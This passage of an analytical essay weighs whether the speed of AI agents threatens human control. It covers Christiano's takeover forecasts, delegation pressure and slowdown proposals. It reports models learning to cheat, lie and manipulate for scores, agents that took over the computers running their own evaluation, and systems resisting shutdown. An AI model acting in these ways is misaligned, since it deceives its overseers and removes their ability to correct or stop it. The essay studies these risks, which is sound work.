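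Such an extrapolation assumes that no part of the loop weakens, but Cunningham and colleagues describe how one part might. If a program uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can at most make it twice as fast, so progress there comes in a spurt and then ends. Research also needs experiments, which take computing power and time. Davidson considered this the best objection to very fast progress but not a decisive one, because AI researchers with plenty of time to think could plan experiments better, catch bugs beforehand and stop unpromising runs early. METR concluded that no serious bottleneck lies ahead, but only for the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

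Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be confined to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become vastly better at work that a program can score while improving slowly at managing a hospital. AI would then develop quickly without changing society quickly, but that wouldn't necessarily be safe. The narrow abilities may well include programming, and an agent that programs extremely well can probably break into computers.

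### Faster defence and the choice to delegate

AI that brings risks sooner may also help people detect and deal with them sooner, so faster events don't have to mean less control. AI Impacts lists this among the main counterarguments. If attacks become ten times as fast and automated monitors stop them ten times as fast, the damage per attack need not grow.

The defender often has more to do, though. Suppose an AI system finds a weakness in widely used software, and an attacker and the software's maker learn of it at the same time. The attacker can use it at once. The maker has to write and test a fix, which thousands of customers then have to install. AI can write the fix quickly, but installing it may still have to wait, for example until a hospital can restart its computers without disrupting an operation.

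A defence that works at machine speed also leaves people out of the individual decisions, but they can keep meaningful control if they set the rules and can revise them. Nobody at the Chicago exchange decided to halt trading during the flash crash, but people had written the rule that halted it and could change that rule afterwards. The premise that human involvement could become negligible is therefore alarming only if people also lose the ability to set and revise the rules.

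They might still give up that ability, and competition is the main reason to fear they will. Designers automated much of the work of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, for example, because incoming missiles can leave a crew very little time to respond. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the batteries operated largely automatically and that crews had been trained to trust the software. That arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, and friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions.

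The army had prepared for attacks that would leave its crews no time, and it kept the same arrangement when crews had more time. If one side expects the other to let machines decide, it may feel it has to do the same, even if both would prefer slower weapons. According to BetaKit, Christiano warned of a similar problem with AI, because refusing to use these systems is risky when rival companies and nations use them.

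But the Patriot case also shows people taking some control back. The board recommended that operators become more involved, and nothing in the batteries prevented this. Recklessness can also put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Armies and criminal groups have no regulator that can suspend their operations in this way, so the pressure to delegate is probably hardest to resist in war and cyberattacks, where speed also matters most.

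### How much human steering matters now

The last premise assumes that people currently steer the future and that this keeps it from going badly. AI Impacts lists doubts about how much deliberate steering contributes to a civilisation's survival. For example, nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and most people would not want to undo it. Cities also get enough bread without anyone deciding the total number of loaves to bake.

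People do steer by correcting mistakes, however, which takes time. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987. Thirteen years was soon enough because the damage built up over decades. If it had built up over two years, the same response would have come far too late.

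Markets also respond to what people want without a planner, because people do the work and buy the goods. That link could weaken if AI systems did most of the work and made most of the purchases. Unplanned futures have often suited people well, but in the past they always resulted from people's choices.

Another objection, noted by AI Impacts, is that the argument seems to support worry about many technologies and may not identify the ones that deserve it. Mobile phones spread across the world in about two decades and changed daily life before anyone understood the effects, but few people consider them a threat to human survival.

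The natural reply is that AI agents, unlike phones, can make decisions for their owners. That difference is real, but it changes the argument, because the danger then comes from handing over decisions. Speed adds to this danger by encouraging people to hand over more decisions and leaving less time to take them back.

### The premise about aims

If a bank's agent pays exactly the invoices its managers would have approved, making it a thousand times faster means it pays the same invoices sooner. Speed increases the effect of whatever a system does, but it doesn't determine whether the system does something people would reject.

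A fast system can cause great damage by mistake, as Knight Capital's software did. But the software didn't stop technicians from switching it off, and the losses ended the same morning. People usually lose control permanently only if something keeps pushing events in a direction they reject and prevents them from correcting it. The argument from speed therefore also depends on the premise that AI systems will pursue aims people would reject and will resist correction.

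An AI system could resist human control without hatred or consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources, continued operation or greater freedom may be useful to a system for almost any task, though whether it seeks them depends on the system and its limits. An agent told to finish a calculation might try to avoid a shutdown simply because it would leave the calculation unfinished.

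A person could also supply the harmful aim, for example by ordering a swarm of agents to attack a power grid. The result could be a disaster, but a human would have chosen it. Or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back, even if no single system had this as a goal. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that delegation alone doesn't establish a loss of control, since people may keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

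They also insist that each step in the argument for catastrophe needs its own evidence. The speed of agents is not evidence that they have harmful aims, and an agent that cheated in a test may still be unable to defeat every later attempt to stop it. AI Impacts similarly thinks the burden of proof should be higher for claims that AI will destroy humanity than for claims about smaller catastrophes. Speed makes large accidents more likely whatever aims the systems have, so someone can reject the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's survival and still consider fast systems dangerous.

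### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

In his three Toronto lectures, Christiano gave a reason to expect such aims and a short timetable. Near the start, he called the risk of an AI takeover in the next three years high. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

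He traces the bad aims to training. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to seek them and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising this sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, because the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

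In his second lecture, he explained why he expects much more capable systems soon. According to BetaKit, he argued that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October than mathematicians had seen in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He thinks the two fields are alike, though machine learning is messier and needs more computing power. It also attracts far more money. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports another of his examples, a Center for AI Safety test built from freelance jobs that take about ten hours. By his account, AI systems now do about 40% of these jobs acceptably, up from less than 2% a year earlier.

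He expects very capable systems to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons design. Shutting them down would require many people to agree, and the systems could interfere with that agreement.

Christiano's estimates depend on how cautious developers are. If they built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), a week after the first lecture, he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three. He told his audience that such figures aren't based on a quantitative model or a set of similar events, so they express a personal opinion. The rise since September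 mainly reflects how strongly the autumn's news affected him.

That news is limited evidence because the progress in mathematics came in a field where computers can check much of the work. If the acceleration stays narrow in the sense Cunningham and colleagues describe, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well AI would do at politics or running a factory, both of which a takeover might require. Hacking is a more worrying exception, because an agent can quickly find out whether an attack has worked.

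Mowshowitz largely agrees with Christiano, but in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* he says many people probably don't believe that one incident with a much stronger model could grow until humanity couldn't recover. He also lists ways such an incident might end better. The agents could stop seeking further control once they reached their target score, they could hold back because of the consequences, or people could notice while they were still able to stop them.

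In October, before the lectures, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman argued in Liron Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that people could recover from security failures. He expects these failures to do real harm but to stop well short of extinction, which would give people many chances to learn and to halt dangerous development. When Shapira objected that nobody seems able to stop every company, Korman replied that a government could destroy the computers by force.

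The Hugging Face incident offers some support to both sides. OpenAI did contain the agents, and researchers learned a good deal from what happened. But the agents weren't trying to prevent a shutdown, so the incident is little evidence of whether people could stop agents that were. Korman's argument also requires enough time between failures for people to change their methods. It is therefore weakest in the most extreme part of Christiano's forecast, a year when each generation of models is much more capable than the last and arrives before anyone has learned from the previous failure.

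### Calls to pace AI development

Slowing development would give people more of that time. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary global slowdown, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

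METR was working inside Anthropic at the time, and its finding that progress there had doubled came out eight weeks after the essay. The doubling describes the previous year, and Amodei was asking for joint action, so the finding doesn't prove hypocrisy. But it illustrates how weak a voluntary appeal is. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, for the same reason that an army may not want to be the only one whose weapons wait for approval.

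Critics can also point out that a slowdown delays AI's benefits, including better defences. If AI finds software weaknesses before criminals do, a six-month delay leaves those weaknesses open for longer. How much this matters depends on whether the next generation of models would help defenders more than attackers, and nobody can measure that in advance.

Christiano wants developers to slow down now, partly so that they will be able to slow down later. He told Patel that leading companies' security is too weak to protect a very powerful model. If a company stopped work on such a model because it seemed dangerous, a rival might steal it and continue the work, and the company would then face pressure to resume. He would use a slowdown now to improve security and the institutions that judge the risks. Mowshowitz agrees that theft could matter a great deal, but thinks people worry far too much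 about rivals catching up by their own efforts if the leading companies paused.

Slowing AI development would help with the problems caused by its pace, but do little about those caused by how fast AI systems work. Existing agents would work just as fast, and companies could keep giving them more permissions. During a pause, a company would still need holds, spending limits and monitors, though its staff would have longer to test them on the same model.

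Any agreement to slow down would also need a way to check that companies keep to it. Anthropic's redaction of METR's assessment shows why this is difficult. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The information that would let the public verify a slowdown could therefore help competitors break it. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies is one way to avoid this problem, since they can examine the evidence without publishing it. The public would then have to trust the evaluators, and METR's were themselves unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.
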